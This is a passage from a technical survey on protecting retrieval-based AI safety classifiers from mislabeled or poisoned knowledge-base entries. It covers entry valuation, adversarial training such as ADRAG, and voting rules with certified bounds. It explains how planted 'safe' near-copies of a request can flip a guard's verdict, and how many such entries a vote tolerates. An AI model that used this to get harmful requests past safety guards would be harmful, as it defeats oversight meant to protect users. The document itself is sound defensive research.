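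These scans would be better used to choose entries for a person to review. A tight group with mixed labels probably contains a mistake or a difficult boundary in the policy. A tight group with one label may be genuine, but it is worth checking if all its entries arrived within an hour from new accounts. That check requires provenance records, which an operator can also use to give unvetted entries less weight. No one seems to have tested such a scan on a safety classifier.

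### Finding wrong labels by their effect

Another way to find a bad entry is to measure whether the classifier does better or worse with it. Xie and colleagues do this with DemoShapley, their method for scoring the labeled examples in a prompt. They take some examples at random, put them in a random order, and add them to the prompt one at a time. After each addition, they measure the model's accuracy on a separate set of items with known labels. They repeat this with many selections and orders, and an example's value is its average effect:

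value of example i = average of [V(S with i added) − V(S)]

Here S is the set of examples already in the prompt and V is the model's accuracy with them. If adding an example lowers accuracy from 70% to 66% in one order and from 80% to 78% in another, its value over those two orders is −3 percentage points. Averaging over many orders matters because an example can help in one position and hurt in another.

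Examples with low values hurt accuracy. Xie and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B ten random examples of toxic and non-toxic text and then removed five. The model's accuracy was 82.3% when they removed the five with the lowest values and 53.0% when they removed the five with the highest.

Checking the low-valued examples also turns up some wrong labels. Each of the researchers' 100-example pools contained ten mislabeled examples, and the table shows how many of those ten were among the lowest-valued.

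| Task and model | Lowest 10 | Lowest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text, ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Toxic text, GPT-J-6B | 3 | 7 |
| Income, ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Income, GPT-J-6B | 4 | 6 |
| Expected from a random order | 1 | 2 |

On toxic text, a reviewer who checked the 20 lowest-ranked examples would find seven of the ten wrong labels. This is much better than checking at random, but deleting all 20 automatically would also remove 13 correctly labelled examples. A simpler method, which removes one example at a time from the full prompt and measures the change, did nearly as well with ChatGPT-3.5 on toxic text, finding six wrong labels in the lowest 20.

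The calculation takes a lot of computation for a large knowledge base. An operator would have to run the classifier about seven million times to test each of Class-RAG's 7,050 entries in ten different orders, with 100 requests per test. The test would also have to imitate retrieval, because a wrong entry about surgery does harm mainly when someone asks about surgery, and a random set of test requests may include no such questions.

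Valuation, which scores entries by their effect on a test set, is unlikely to catch an entry planted to affect a single request. Unless the test set contains that request or a similar one, the entry changes no verdicts and gets a value near zero. A correct example of a rare harm gets the same score, so a near-zero value is not enough reason to delete an entry.

### Updating, retiring and rolling back

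Correct entries also need attention because they become outdated. Guo and colleagues store each entry with its source, a timestamp and a confidence score, but they do not describe a rule for removing old entries. Age is an unreliable sign that an entry is outdated, because an old jailbreak may still work and a policy change can make last week's entry wrong. It is safer to recheck old entries than to delete them based on age alone.

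To find entries affected by a new policy, an operator needs to know which policy version each label follows. *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image safety classifier, gives its policy, dataset and model a shared version number. When the classifier makes mistakes on a kind of content the policy does not mention, GPT-4o revises the policy. Four other models then filter the dataset under the new version before the next round of training. An operator could apply the same numbering to a knowledge base and its embedding model.

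Storing the reasoning behind each label can reduce the work of relabeling. CaseLaw includes this reasoning with every case. It isn't used in the vote, but auditors can read it. After a policy change, having three labelers check every case in a library of 40,000 would take 120,000 judgments. If the change affected a fifth of the cases and auditors could reliably identify them from the stored reasoning, 24,000 judgments would be enough.

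Relabeling an entry is usually better than deleting it when the example is still useful and only the verdict has changed. Deletion makes more sense when the entry was planted, the record is broken, or nobody can tell what the right label is.

When an operator finds that many entries are bad but can't identify them all, the quickest response is to roll the knowledge base back to a copy saved before the problem began. This also discards every good entry added since. If the knowledge base records where entries came from, the operator can instead delete everything from the compromised source, or restore the old copy and add back newer entries from trusted sources.

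The saved copy has to predate the bad entry. An operator could easily take weeks to notice something like SED's overbroad rule, and by then every recent copy could contain it. With a log of the entries retrieved for each request, the operator could see which past verdicts a bad entry might have changed.

Rolling back the knowledge base may not be enough if the classifier is also trained on it. Guo and colleagues describe gradually updating their classifier's weights to match the changing entries. Deleting a bad entry after it has influenced that training keeps it out of future searches but doesn't undo its effect on the weights.

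## Does training on corrupted context make the classifier robust?

Some bad entries will get past any check, so a classifier will sometimes retrieve one. Developers can prepare for this by corrupting the retrieved entries during training while keeping the correct verdict as the target. Training then penalizes the classifier whenever a bad entry leads it to the wrong verdict.

The most developed safety classifier of this kind is ADRAG (Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guard), which Guo and colleagues at Apple described in September 2025. It did better than the same model without retrieval on nine of ten benchmarks and tied on the tenth. The experiments don't establish that training on corrupted entries caused the improvement.

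### How ADRAG learns

ADRAG starts with a "teacher", a version of the open model ModernBERT with 395 million parameters. ModernBERT is fast because it produces a label instead of writing text. The teacher learns to label requests using retrieved examples. If no example passes the similarity threshold, the teacher labels the request without examples.

Guo and colleagues then corrupt the context in four ways:

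- A language model without safety training rewrites the retrieved entries so that they become ambiguous or contradict their original labels. This imitates a knowledge base with errors in it.
- Other embedding models and similarity measures choose the entries, including one that matches shared words. The teacher therefore sees what a different search would have returned.
- A looser similarity threshold admits entries that are only loosely related to the request.
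- Small edits change characters and reorder words in both the request and the entries, without changing the meaning.

Only the rewritten entries resemble mislabeling or poisoning. To make them harder for the guard, Guo and colleagues trained the 22-billion-parameter rewriting model with reinforcement learning. The model earned a reward only when the guard misclassified a rewritten entry, and the reward was larger when the guard was more confident in its mistake. If the guard gave the correct label a probability of 10%, for example, the reward was 0.9. This training raised the rewriting model's success rate by about 6% over prompting alone.

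The reward has a weakness, because it measures whether the guard misjudges the rewritten entry itself, rather than whether the entry changes the verdict on another request when retrieved from the knowledge base. A plainly worded entry with the wrong label would receive no reward if the guard classified it correctly, even though it could be very misleading as an example.

### The loss

During training, the teacher's weights change so as to reduce this total:

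L_total = L_train + λ · L_adv

L_train = (1/N) Σ CE(F(xᵢ, D(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

L_adv = (1/N) Σ CE(F(xᵢ, D′(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

N is the number of training requests, xᵢ is one of them, and yᵢ is its correct label. D(xᵢ) is the set of entries retrieved for it, D′(xᵢ) is the corrupted version of that set, and F is the teacher. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the teacher gives to the correct label. λ is the weight given to the corrupted contexts.

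Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with the ordinary entries and 0.4 with the corrupted ones. The two losses are 0.11 and 0.92, and with λ = 0.5 the total is about 0.56. If further training raises the 0.4 to 0.8, the total falls to about 0.22. Both terms use the same correct label, so the total is lowest when the teacher gives that label a high probability with both contexts.

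Adversarial training usually means repeatedly finding the corruption that hurts the current model most and training on it. For ADRAG, Guo and colleagues prepare all the corrupted contexts before this training begins, so the contexts can't be updated as the teacher's weaknesses change.

The deployed classifier is a smaller "student" with 149 million parameters. It learns by distillation, imitating the teacher's probabilities. At first only the teacher trains, then both train together, and finally the student trains alone. The student's average F1 over the ten benchmarks was 0.821, and the teacher's was 0.831. A model of the student's size that learned directly from corrupted contexts reached only 0.792, even with six times as many tuning runs. The system, including the search, answers in under six milliseconds at 300 requests per second.

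The published distillation formula compares the teacher and student models on ordinary retrieved entries. If the student's training never includes corrupted entries, it can only learn the teacher's resistance to them indirectly.

### What improved

Guo and colleagues trained ADRAG on the WildMix and Dynahate datasets for the main comparison. The teacher's mean F1 across the ten benchmarks, weighted equally, was 0.867, compared with 0.849 for the same ModernBERT model without retrieval. The largest gain was on JailJudge, where F1 rose from 0.601 to 0.650.

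The knowledge base came from the training portions of the benchmark datasets, with the test items left out, so ADRAG could look up labeled examples from much the same source as the test requests. This is a fair test of ADRAG with a well-stocked knowledge base, but it provides little evidence about how ADRAG would perform with a noisy, outdated or poisoned one.

In a smaller experiment that separates the stages, Guo and colleagues trained four models on WildJailbreak alone and tested them on six datasets. The table shows F1 scores and an average that gives larger datasets more weight.

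| Test set | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval, trained on corrupted context | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.939 |
| WildMix | 0.861 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.622 | 0.689 | 0.703 |
| ToxiGen | 0.395 | 0.407 | 0.451 | 0.418 |
| Prosocial | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.629 |
| Dynahate | 0.528 | 0.471 | 0.516 | 0.518 |
| Weighted average | 0.557 | 0.563 | 0.600 | 0.592 |

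Plain retrieval hardly helped, and it scored slightly worse than no retrieval when every dataset is weighted equally (0.653 against 0.656). Most of the improvement appeared when Guo and colleagues added the corrupted contexts.

On Dynahate, where most retrieved labels are wrong for the request, plain retrieval lowered the score by 0.057. Training on corrupted context recovered about four-fifths of that loss, but the classifier would still have done better without a knowledge base. In the main comparison, however, where the training data included Dynahate, ADRAG outscored the model without retrieval, 0.889 to 0.861.

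The low scores also limit what the small experiment can show. A score near 0.5 on Dynahate is about what guessing would achieve if the two labels were equally common, and the scores on ToxiGen are lower. Models trained only on jailbreaks classified hate speech poorly, with or without retrieval. A gain of a few points for such a model may not carry over to a classifier accurate enough to deploy.

### More examples or better training?

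The two retrieval models in that experiment differed in their similarity threshold as well as their training. The threshold was 0.85 for plain retrieval and 0.6 for the model trained on corrupted context, which therefore received examples with far more requests. The table shows the share of requests that had at least one example and the change in F1 score between the two models.

| Test set | Requests with examples, plain retrieval | Requests with examples, corrupted-context training | Change in F1 |
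|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.54% | 98.87% | 0.000 |
| WildMix | 13.83% | 97.00% | +0.003 |
| ToxicChat | 14.40% | 78.64% | +0.067 |
| ToxiGen | 49.68% | 99.67% | +0.044 |
| Prosocial | 19.84% | 99.55% | +0.040 |
| Dynahate | 59.06% | 99.59% | +0.045 |

The improvement could come from the training, the additional examples, or both. Guo and colleagues present the lower threshold as a benefit of their method, arguing that plain retrieval needs a strict threshold to keep out noise, while a classifier that has learned to handle noise can use many more examples. That is reasonable, but they don't report how plain retrieval performs at 0.6, so it's unclear whether the lower threshold would have hurt it. Running the corrupted-context model at 0.85 would also help separate the two effects.

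Differences between datasets give some evidence that extra examples don't explain all of the improvement. The models improved least on WildJailbreak and WildMix, the datasets that gained the most examples. But the models already scored well on both, so they had less room to improve.

On Dynahate, the lower similarity threshold could have helped by diluting the most misleading examples. At 0.85, the classifier may receive only near-copies of the request with the opposite label. At 0.6, it also receives less similar entries, some of which will have the right label. This might also help a classifier that wasn't trained on corrupted context.

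Some of the differences are also small enough to be chance. Plain retrieval scored 0.004 higher than no retrieval on WildJailbreak, although it found examples for only about one request in 200. Those few examples are unlikely to explain the difference, which probably reflects variation between training runs. The average gain from plain retrieval, 0.006, is barely larger. Guo and colleagues tried more than 2,000 combinations of settings, and for the main model without retrieval they looked for the settings with the best average on the ten benchmarks themselves. Picking the best of many runs tends to produce slightly higher scores than a fresh test would.

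The main gap is that Guo and colleagues report no results for a deliberately poisoned knowledge base or one with a known share of wrong labels. Dynahate's natural mismatches are the nearest substitute. F1 also combines missed harm with false refusals, so the scores can't show whether the training protects against both. No independent replication of ADRAG seems to have appeared.

### Can a classifier ignore only the bad entries?

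A classifier could do well in this kind of training by giving less weight to all retrieved entries. That would make it harder to update as well as harder to mislead.

Suppose a new kind of harmful request appears, and the classifier initially estimates a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The operator then adds an almost identical example, labeled "unsafe". If the classifier has learned that labels are right 99% of the time, it should multiply the odds of "unsafe" by 99 (0.99/0.01). That raises the odds from 1:9 to 11:1, a probability of 92%, and the classifier blocks the request. If it has learned that labels are right only 80% of the time, it should multiply the odds by 4. The probability then rises to 31%, so with a 50% cut-off the request gets through, even though the operator's label was correct.

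Training with cross-entropy teaches a classifier to rely on retrieved examples according to how reliable they were in training. If developers corrupt far more labels in training than are wrong in the real knowledge base, the classifier will probably rely on the knowledge base too little. With λ = 1, corrupted contexts count as much as clean ones in the training loss, although many entries in the corrupted contexts still have correct labels.

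The classifier could do better if bad entries had detectable signs, such as a label that doesn't fit the text or an entry that contradicts the others. But a label that seems not to fit can also be the first sign of a new policy. After the policy revision at Xiaohongshu, for instance, correct new labels would have conflicted with what an older classifier had learned. Training a classifier to reject surprising labels could make it slow to adapt to such a change.

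ADRAG's results don't show how much of this happened. Running the trained teacher with no retrieved entries would help test it. If the teacher scored just as well, the gains would have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the extra variety in its training data. Another test would be to change correct entries after training and count how many verdicts change to match.

### What earlier work on question answering found

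In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to answer questions, aiming for a model that benefits from relevant text without being hurt by irrelevant text. They paired each training question with the top search result, a low-ranked one, or a passage retrieved for another question, with equal probability. For simple factual questions, 1,000 training examples were enough to meet this goal.

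With random passages, a model that had only been given examples in its prompt lost more than 10 points on average. The fine-tuned model did about as well as one trained and tested without retrieval, so it had learned to ignore useless text. It could still use helpful text when given low-ranked results, beating the model without retrieval by 3.8 points on one dataset and 2.8 on another, though it did slightly worse on a third.

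Mixing bad passages into the training data helped mostly when the test passages were bad too. The model trained on this mix scored 3.2 points higher than a model trained only on the best search results when tested with random passages, but only 0.2 points higher when tested with the best results.

This is encouraging for irrelevant entries, but a passage about the wrong actor is easier to disregard than a near-copy of the request with the wrong label. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) study a closer case in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. They distinguish irrelevant passages, passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer, and "counterfactual" passages, in which they replaced the correct answer with a false one. The counterfactual passages most resemble mislabeled entries, and they did the most damage to models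 without special training.

Their method, RAAT, prepares four versions of each question. One has only a correct passage, and the others add one kind of noise each. At every step, RAAT measures the model's loss on all four and trains on the worst, with a penalty for uneven performance:

L = L_max + w · (L_max − L_min)²

L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest of the four losses, and w is 0.1. If the losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2, the result is 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.0² = 1.3. The model also learns to identify which kind of noise it has received. Unlike ADRAG, RAAT chooses training examples according to the model's current weaknesses, but only from versions made in advance.

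The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one after Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B in different ways. The average covers all four versions of the questions.

| Training | Correct passage only | Correct passage and a false one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passages only | 74.0% | 65.4% | 69.6% |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 73.8% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
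| All four versions of every question | 80.2% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| RAAT | 83.1% | 82.1% | 82.2% |

Simply training on all four versions produced about four-fifths of the total improvement. ADRAG's fixed contexts may therefore be less of a handicap than they seem, as long as they cover the right kinds of error.

The test was easier than a poisoned knowledge base would be. The correct passage was always present, so the model could succeed by learning to recognize it, whereas a safety classifier may retrieve only misleading examples. Fang and colleagues also generated the test noise in the same way as the training noise, but an attacker could use a different kind.

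RAAT's advantage disappeared in an independent test with ordinary search results. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods on four question-answering datasets. With Llama 2 7B, RAAT averaged 40.6% exact matches, about the same as Yoran and colleagues' method (40.7%) and training on a randomly chosen search result (41.1%). With the stronger Llama 3 8B, RAAT reached 44.3%, while training on a random result reached 48.3%. Another elaborate method, which penalizes differences in performance between kinds of context, led by five points with Llama 2 but trailed training on random results by more than a point with Llama 3.

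Ding and colleagues conclude that better models need less of this training. They suggest that the added constraints may even hinder a model that already handles noise well. ADRAG's teacher is smaller than any model they tested, so it may be among those that benefit most. A guard built on a large language model might gain less. But their test used naturally noisy search results, with no deliberately false passages, so it doesn't show whether strong models can do without training against poison.

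The evidence on wrong labels is further from practice. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn simple mathematical functions from examples. Adding noise to the training set made these models more resistant to wrong labels in the examples they received later. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a paper on models that make predictions from tables, describes earlier research in which training against weak attacks sometimes also protected against stronger ones. ADRAG's training would need to do the same, because its rewritten entries are probably weaker than what a determined attacker would write.

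An operator can also add the corrupted examples to the store without retraining the model. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, studied language models that classify text with the help of retrieved examples. Their method, DARD, adds attacked versions of examples to the retrieval pool. They report that it reduced attack success by 15% compared with other methods, and they recommend it because adversarial training is expensive for large models. Expense is less of an obstacle for a model as small as ADRAG's, but an operator could add attacked requests with correct labels within minutes and remove them if they caused trouble.

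### Training the search instead

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, train the embedding model to rank poisoned passages lower, so that fewer of them reach the language model. RAGuard is also a question-answering defense. The researchers had a language model rewrite correct passages by adding invented facts, reversing key facts, or inserting faulty reasoning. They then fine-tuned a small embedding model with this loss:

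L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

Here s is the cosine similarity, q is the question, d⁺ is the correct passage and d⁻ is a passage that should rank below it. In 30% of the training examples, d⁻ was a poisoned rewrite of the correct passage. In the rest, it was a clean passage chosen at random. The loss reaches zero only when the correct passage scores at least 0.2 higher than d⁻. If the correct passage scores 0.80 and the poisoned one 0.75, the loss is 0.15, and training pushes the two scores apart.

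Kumar and colleagues write in their summary that this training reduces attack success without eliminating it. Their detailed results support that at only one of four poisoning levels. They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned passage ranked above the correct one and misled the language model. The published rates on the Natural Questions dataset correspond to these numbers of successful attacks:

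| Share poisoned | Questions that retrieved poison | Successes, ordinary search | Successes, trained search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 69 | 7 | 5 |
| 20% | 139 | 4 | 9 |
| 30% | 190 | 10 | 13 |

The benefit at 10% amounts to two questions. Over all four levels, the trained search allowed 30 successful attacks and the ordinary one 23. These counts are too small to show that the training made things worse, but they are no evidence that it helped. On a medical collection with many more affected questions, the two rates were nearly equal (0.7% and 0.8%). Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the small samples, and note that they ran each condition once and did not test the original PoisonedRAG attack.

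The training did improve ordinary retrieval. At 10% poisoning, the correct passage was among the top five for 31.9% of questions, up from 25.9%. Kumar and colleagues warn that part of this gain may come from the embedding model memorizing which passages go with the training questions.

This approach has a more basic limit for a safety classifier, because an embedding model that compares only texts can't detect a wrong label. If an attacker copies a harmful request into the knowledge base and labels it "safe", its text is identical to that of a correctly labeled entry. The training might still help with misleading neighbors if d⁺ were a request with the same label as the input and d⁻ were a similarly worded request with the opposite label. Kumar and colleagues did not test the training on safety labels.

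RAGuard's second layer needs no training and did much better. The system answers each question with all five retrieved passages, and then answers it again five times, leaving out a different passage each time. Every passage gets a score:

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the full answer and the answer without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that passage is removed. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers again using the rest. Kumar and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions at 10% and 30% poisoning, and no attack succeeded at either level. They say it takes six calls to the language model per question instead of one. Batching the calls reduces the delay.

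The scoring measures a passage's influence, so filtering can remove correct passages too. At 30% poisoning, with the trained search, filtering reduced the share of questions with the correct passage among the results from 31.8% to 27.4%. In a safety classifier, the entry that identifies "I Deserve to Bleed" as a song could easily score highest, because removing it would change the verdict.

Kumar and colleagues also expect the filter to miss attacks that use several passages. If two passages make the same false claim, removing one leaves the other in place, so the answer stays the same and neither gets a high score. They have written code to test this but have not published results.

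## How can the influence of a single bad entry be limited?

Even with checks and training, a classifier may still retrieve a bad entry and follow it. An operator can limit the damage further by choosing a decision rule that no single entry can control. For simple rules, the operator can calculate how many planted entries an attacker would need to reverse a verdict. No such formula exists for a language model that reads all the entries in one prompt, so an operator who wants a guarantee has to run the model several times.

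### Counting votes

Suppose a classifier retrieves the five entries nearest to a request and blocks the request if most of them are labeled "unsafe". For one harmful request, all five are labeled "unsafe". A planted "safe" entry that is closer to the request than those five replaces the most distant one, making the vote four to one. A second planted entry makes it three to two, and a third makes it two to three, so the request gets through.

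One of RAR's rules blocks a request if any of the top three documents is flagged. Under this rule, an attacker needs to plant only one document to make the system refuse a harmless request.

More generally, suppose the classifier blocks a request when at least t of its k retrieved entries are labeled "unsafe". If the correct entries all agree, an attacker needs t planted entries to block a harmless request and k − t + 1 to admit a harmful one. With five retrieved entries, the numbers are:

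| "Unsafe" entries needed to block | Planted entries that block a harmless request | Planted entries that admit a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each row adds up to k + 1, so moving the threshold increases protection against one error only by reducing protection against the other. Real requests are often easier to attack than the table suggests, because correct entries that are misleading for the request may already count toward the attacker's side. Retrieving more entries protects against both errors, since a majority of 15 entries, for example, takes eight. But the extra entries resemble the request less, so their labels are less likely to fit it.

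The operator could instead let every entry above a similarity threshold vote. A planted entry then adds a vote without pushing out a correct one, so an attacker needs six "safe" entries to outvote five "unsafe" ones. This method works badly for requests with few similar entries. At Guo and colleagues' strict threshold, most requests in WildMix had no match, so a single planted entry could decide the result unless the system required a minimum number of matches.

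### Unequal votes and quotas

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a guard that stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples and classifies each request by a vote of the 13 nearest. If the votes were equal, an attacker would need seven planted examples to overturn a unanimous result. But kNNGuard weights each vote by 1 divided by the example's distance from the request, so the number needed depends on how close the planted examples are.

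In one of Ronchetti's tests, the average distance from short inputs to their 13 nearest examples was about 0.7. Twelve correct examples at that distance have a combined weight of 17. One planted near-copy of the request, at a distance of 0.05, has a weight of 20 and outvotes them all. An attacker who knows their request in advance can easily write a near-copy of it. If the operator capped the weights so that no example could count more than three times as much as another, the attacker would need to plant four examples.

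kNNGuard combines several such votes, and Ronchetti did not test it with poisoned examples, so the effect on its final verdict is unknown. Unequal weights can also protect a classifier, as in MEMBRANE, where unvetted entries count for less in the ranking.

Class-RAG always retrieves two safe entries and two unsafe ones, so planted "safe" entries can fill at most two of the four places, however many an attacker adds. But this quota doesn't limit how strongly the classifier follows those entries, as the reversed-library test showed.

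A quota can even make a planted entry easier to retrieve. A harmless question about baking probably has no close "unsafe" neighbors, but Class-RAG still retrieves two "unsafe" entries. A planted entry about baking labeled "unsafe" would be one of the two, and it wouldn't need to outrank any correct entries about baking.

### Guarantees for nearest-neighbor votes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned this kind of counting into a theorem. If the winning label has s₁ votes and the runner-up has s₂, the verdict cannot change as long as the number of poisoned entries is no more than

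⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The division by two is there because one poisoned entry can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. A vote of five to zero tolerates two poisoned entries, four to one tolerates one, and three to two tolerates none. The result covers added, altered and deleted entries, whatever they contain, and it holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

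The theorem assumes that every entry has one equal vote, that a fixed rule breaks ties, and that nobody has tampered with the embedding model. kNNGuard violates the first assumption because it weights votes. CaseLaw comes closer to meeting it. If all 16 of its retrieved cases qualified to vote and agreed, seven poisoned cases could not change the result.

An operator who suspects that the store already contains planted entries may also want to know whether removing them would change a verdict. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) shows that for up to n planted entries, only the k + n nearest entries matter. Suppose k is five, n is two, and six of the seven nearest entries say "unsafe". In the worst case, both planted entries are among those six. Removing them leaves four "unsafe" votes and one "safe" vote, so the verdict is still "unsafe". This check doesn't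 cover correct entries that an attacker has deleted or relabeled.

Jia and colleagues tested their guarantee on image recognition, where very large votes were practical. In the nearest-neighbor version, 5,000 images voted on the label of each new one. In Class-RAG, 5,000 examples would be 71% of the library, so almost every request would get the same result. With fewer votes, the image classifier was more accurate when there was no attack, but the guarantee weakened faster as the number of poisoned images grew.

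Better features strengthened the guarantee by raising certified accuracy, the share of test items that the system provably gets right despite the poison. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, features from the pretrained model CLIP raised it by 43% when the attacker could poison 500 images. For a safety classifier, embeddings that group entries by label more reliably, as NoteCap's extracts seem to, should similarly produce more one-sided votes.

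A verdict that an attacker can't change may still be wrong. For example, a guarantee against poisoning would not have corrected a fault that Ronchetti found in kNNGuard. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, the part of kNNGuard that uses the language model's internal states separated harmful from harmless prompts barely better than chance. The stored examples were all short, and using examples of similar length to the prompt improved the results.

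### Judging each entry separately

Entries don't cast separate votes when a language model reads them all in one prompt. One entry can change how the model interprets the others, and no formula limits by how much. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, get around this by having the model read the retrieved passages separately. Their system, RobustRAG, answers questions. On multiple-choice questions, the task most like choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", it works as follows:

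1. The system retrieves k passages, normally ten.
2. The model answers the question once for each passage, without access to the others.
3. The most common answer wins.

Suppose an attacker gets k′ planted passages into the k retrieved results, pushing out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones. The remaining k − k′ genuine passages still produce the same answers. If the leading answer among them is more than k′ votes ahead, the planted passages can't change the outcome. With ten passages, one of them planted, a six-to-three lead among the other nine is safe, but a five-to-four lead could become a tie.

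Xiang and colleagues tested having the model read each passage separately, using 100 questions and passages from Google Search. Mistral-7B answered 81% of the questions correctly without an attack, and for 71% they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever one planted passage contained. The figures for Llama 2 7B were 78% and 69%. Llama answered 79% correctly when it read all the passages together, so reading them separately lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point. Mistral took about 1.6 times as long to read the passages separately as to read them together.

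The model can also read the passages in small groups. On questions with short written answers, larger groups generally improved accuracy but weakened the guarantee, because there were fewer votes. If one group contains every passage, as in a classifier like Class-RAG, there is only one vote, and a single planted passage could control it. Such a classifier may resist many bad entries in practice, but operators can find this out only by testing, and a new attack may work better than the ones they tried.

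RobustRAG's guarantee also depends on how many planted passages the search returns, which RobustRAG does not limit. When five of the ten passages were corrupt, the provable accuracy fell to zero. *EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of RobustRAG for written answers against five planted documents per question. With Llama 2 on Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 43% to 4%, although the system gave the attacker's answer only 11% of the time. Accuracy was 51% in Xiang and colleagues' own test with one planted passage, but the two tests used different setups, so the comparison is rough.

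Researchers have not published a safety classifier that reads entries separately, but one could plausibly be built by adapting an earlier method. Jia and colleagues describe this method, which divides the training data into fixed parts, trains a classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote. An operator could similarly divide a knowledge base into five parts and have the classifier judge each request five times, each time using the nearest safe and unsafe entries from a different part. A new entry would belong to only one part and could affect only one verdict, so two planted entries could not overturn a unanimous result.

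Each part would hold only a fifth of the entries, which would probably lower accuracy, as shrinking Class-RAG's library did. Combining the five verdicts might recover some of the loss. Reading entries separately also works badly when two of them belong together, such as a rule and its exception.

Another option is to keep the single prompt and rerun the classifier with each entry left out in turn. Kumar and colleagues do this in RAGuard to find suspicious passages, but they don't offer a guarantee. The reruns can support a guarantee if the classifier always gives the same verdict for the same text. If at most one entry is bad and all the runs agree, the good entries alone lead to the same verdict, because one of the runs left the bad entry out. With five entries, this takes six runs, including the original. Tolerating two bad entries also requires leaving out every pair, which takes ten more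 runs. When the runs disagree, the system needs a fallback, such as human review, which an attacker could trigger deliberately.

### What newer guarantees assume

Other defenses for question answering also need good passages to outnumber bad ones. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each passage separately, then keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. Its main theorem assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, that a second model detects contradictions reliably enough, and that there are many passages. A safety classifier has only two possible verdicts, so the largest set without contradictions is the passages that give the majority verdict.

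When two sets are equally large, Shen and colleagues prefer the one with higher-ranked passages, because it is hard for an attacker to reach the top of web search results. But in a knowledge base that ranks entries by similarity, an attacker can easily reach the top by copying the expected request.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible subset of a fixed size from the retrieved texts and looks for the center of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the subsets. Most subsets therefore have to be free of poisoned texts. Ten texts, for example, form 45 subsets of two. If two of the texts are poisoned, 28 subsets are clean, which is a majority, but if three are poisoned, only 21 are clean.

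Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far poison can shift the combined embedding. This limit gives little assurance about a safety verdict, since changing one word can reverse the correct label while barely moving the embedding. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which removes documents that have unusual effects on a model's internal states, also relies on an honest majority. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) notes that the usual majority-vote guarantees apply when the vote produces a single decision, whereas retrieval normally selects several documents.

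### Waiting for more evidence

A system can also keep a new entry from influencing verdicts until enough evidence supports it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues at Google, May 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that learns from users' reports of its mistakes without changing the underlying model. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". One rule allows people in confidential roles to share public information, such as the schedule of an event.

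Broad rules let a few reports cover many future requests, but similar requests sometimes need different verdicts. LiSA therefore groups similar reported cases and writes narrow local rules wherever a group contains both labels. One group concerned whether to tell others that a man named Ben had attended a lecture. The local rules allowed mentioning public lectures but not gatherings of fringe groups.

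For each broad rule, LiSA counts the confirmations s and the contradictions c. The simple accuracy, s/(s + c), doesn't reflect how much evidence there is, since without contradictions it is 100% after either one confirmation or fifty. Kim and colleagues instead start by assuming that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the rule's true accuracy. Given the counts, the true accuracy then follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The guard uses the rule only if a low quantile of this distribution clears a threshold. If that is the 10% quantile, for example, there is a 90% chance that the true accuracy is higher than the quantile.

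After s confirmations and no contradictions, the q-quantile is q^(1/(s + 1)). The 10% quantile is therefore 0.1^(1/2) = 0.32 after one confirmation and 0.1^(1/11) = 0.81 after ten. LiSA uses the stricter 5% quantile, with a threshold of 0.55.

| Confirmations | Contradictions | 10% quantile | 5% quantile | Does LiSA use the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.549 | No |
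| 5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.76 | Yes |

Local rules don't have to pass this gate. Kim and colleagues exempt them because they are meant to flag borderline cases, and the guard receives them together with their counts. If no rule applies, the guard decides without one.

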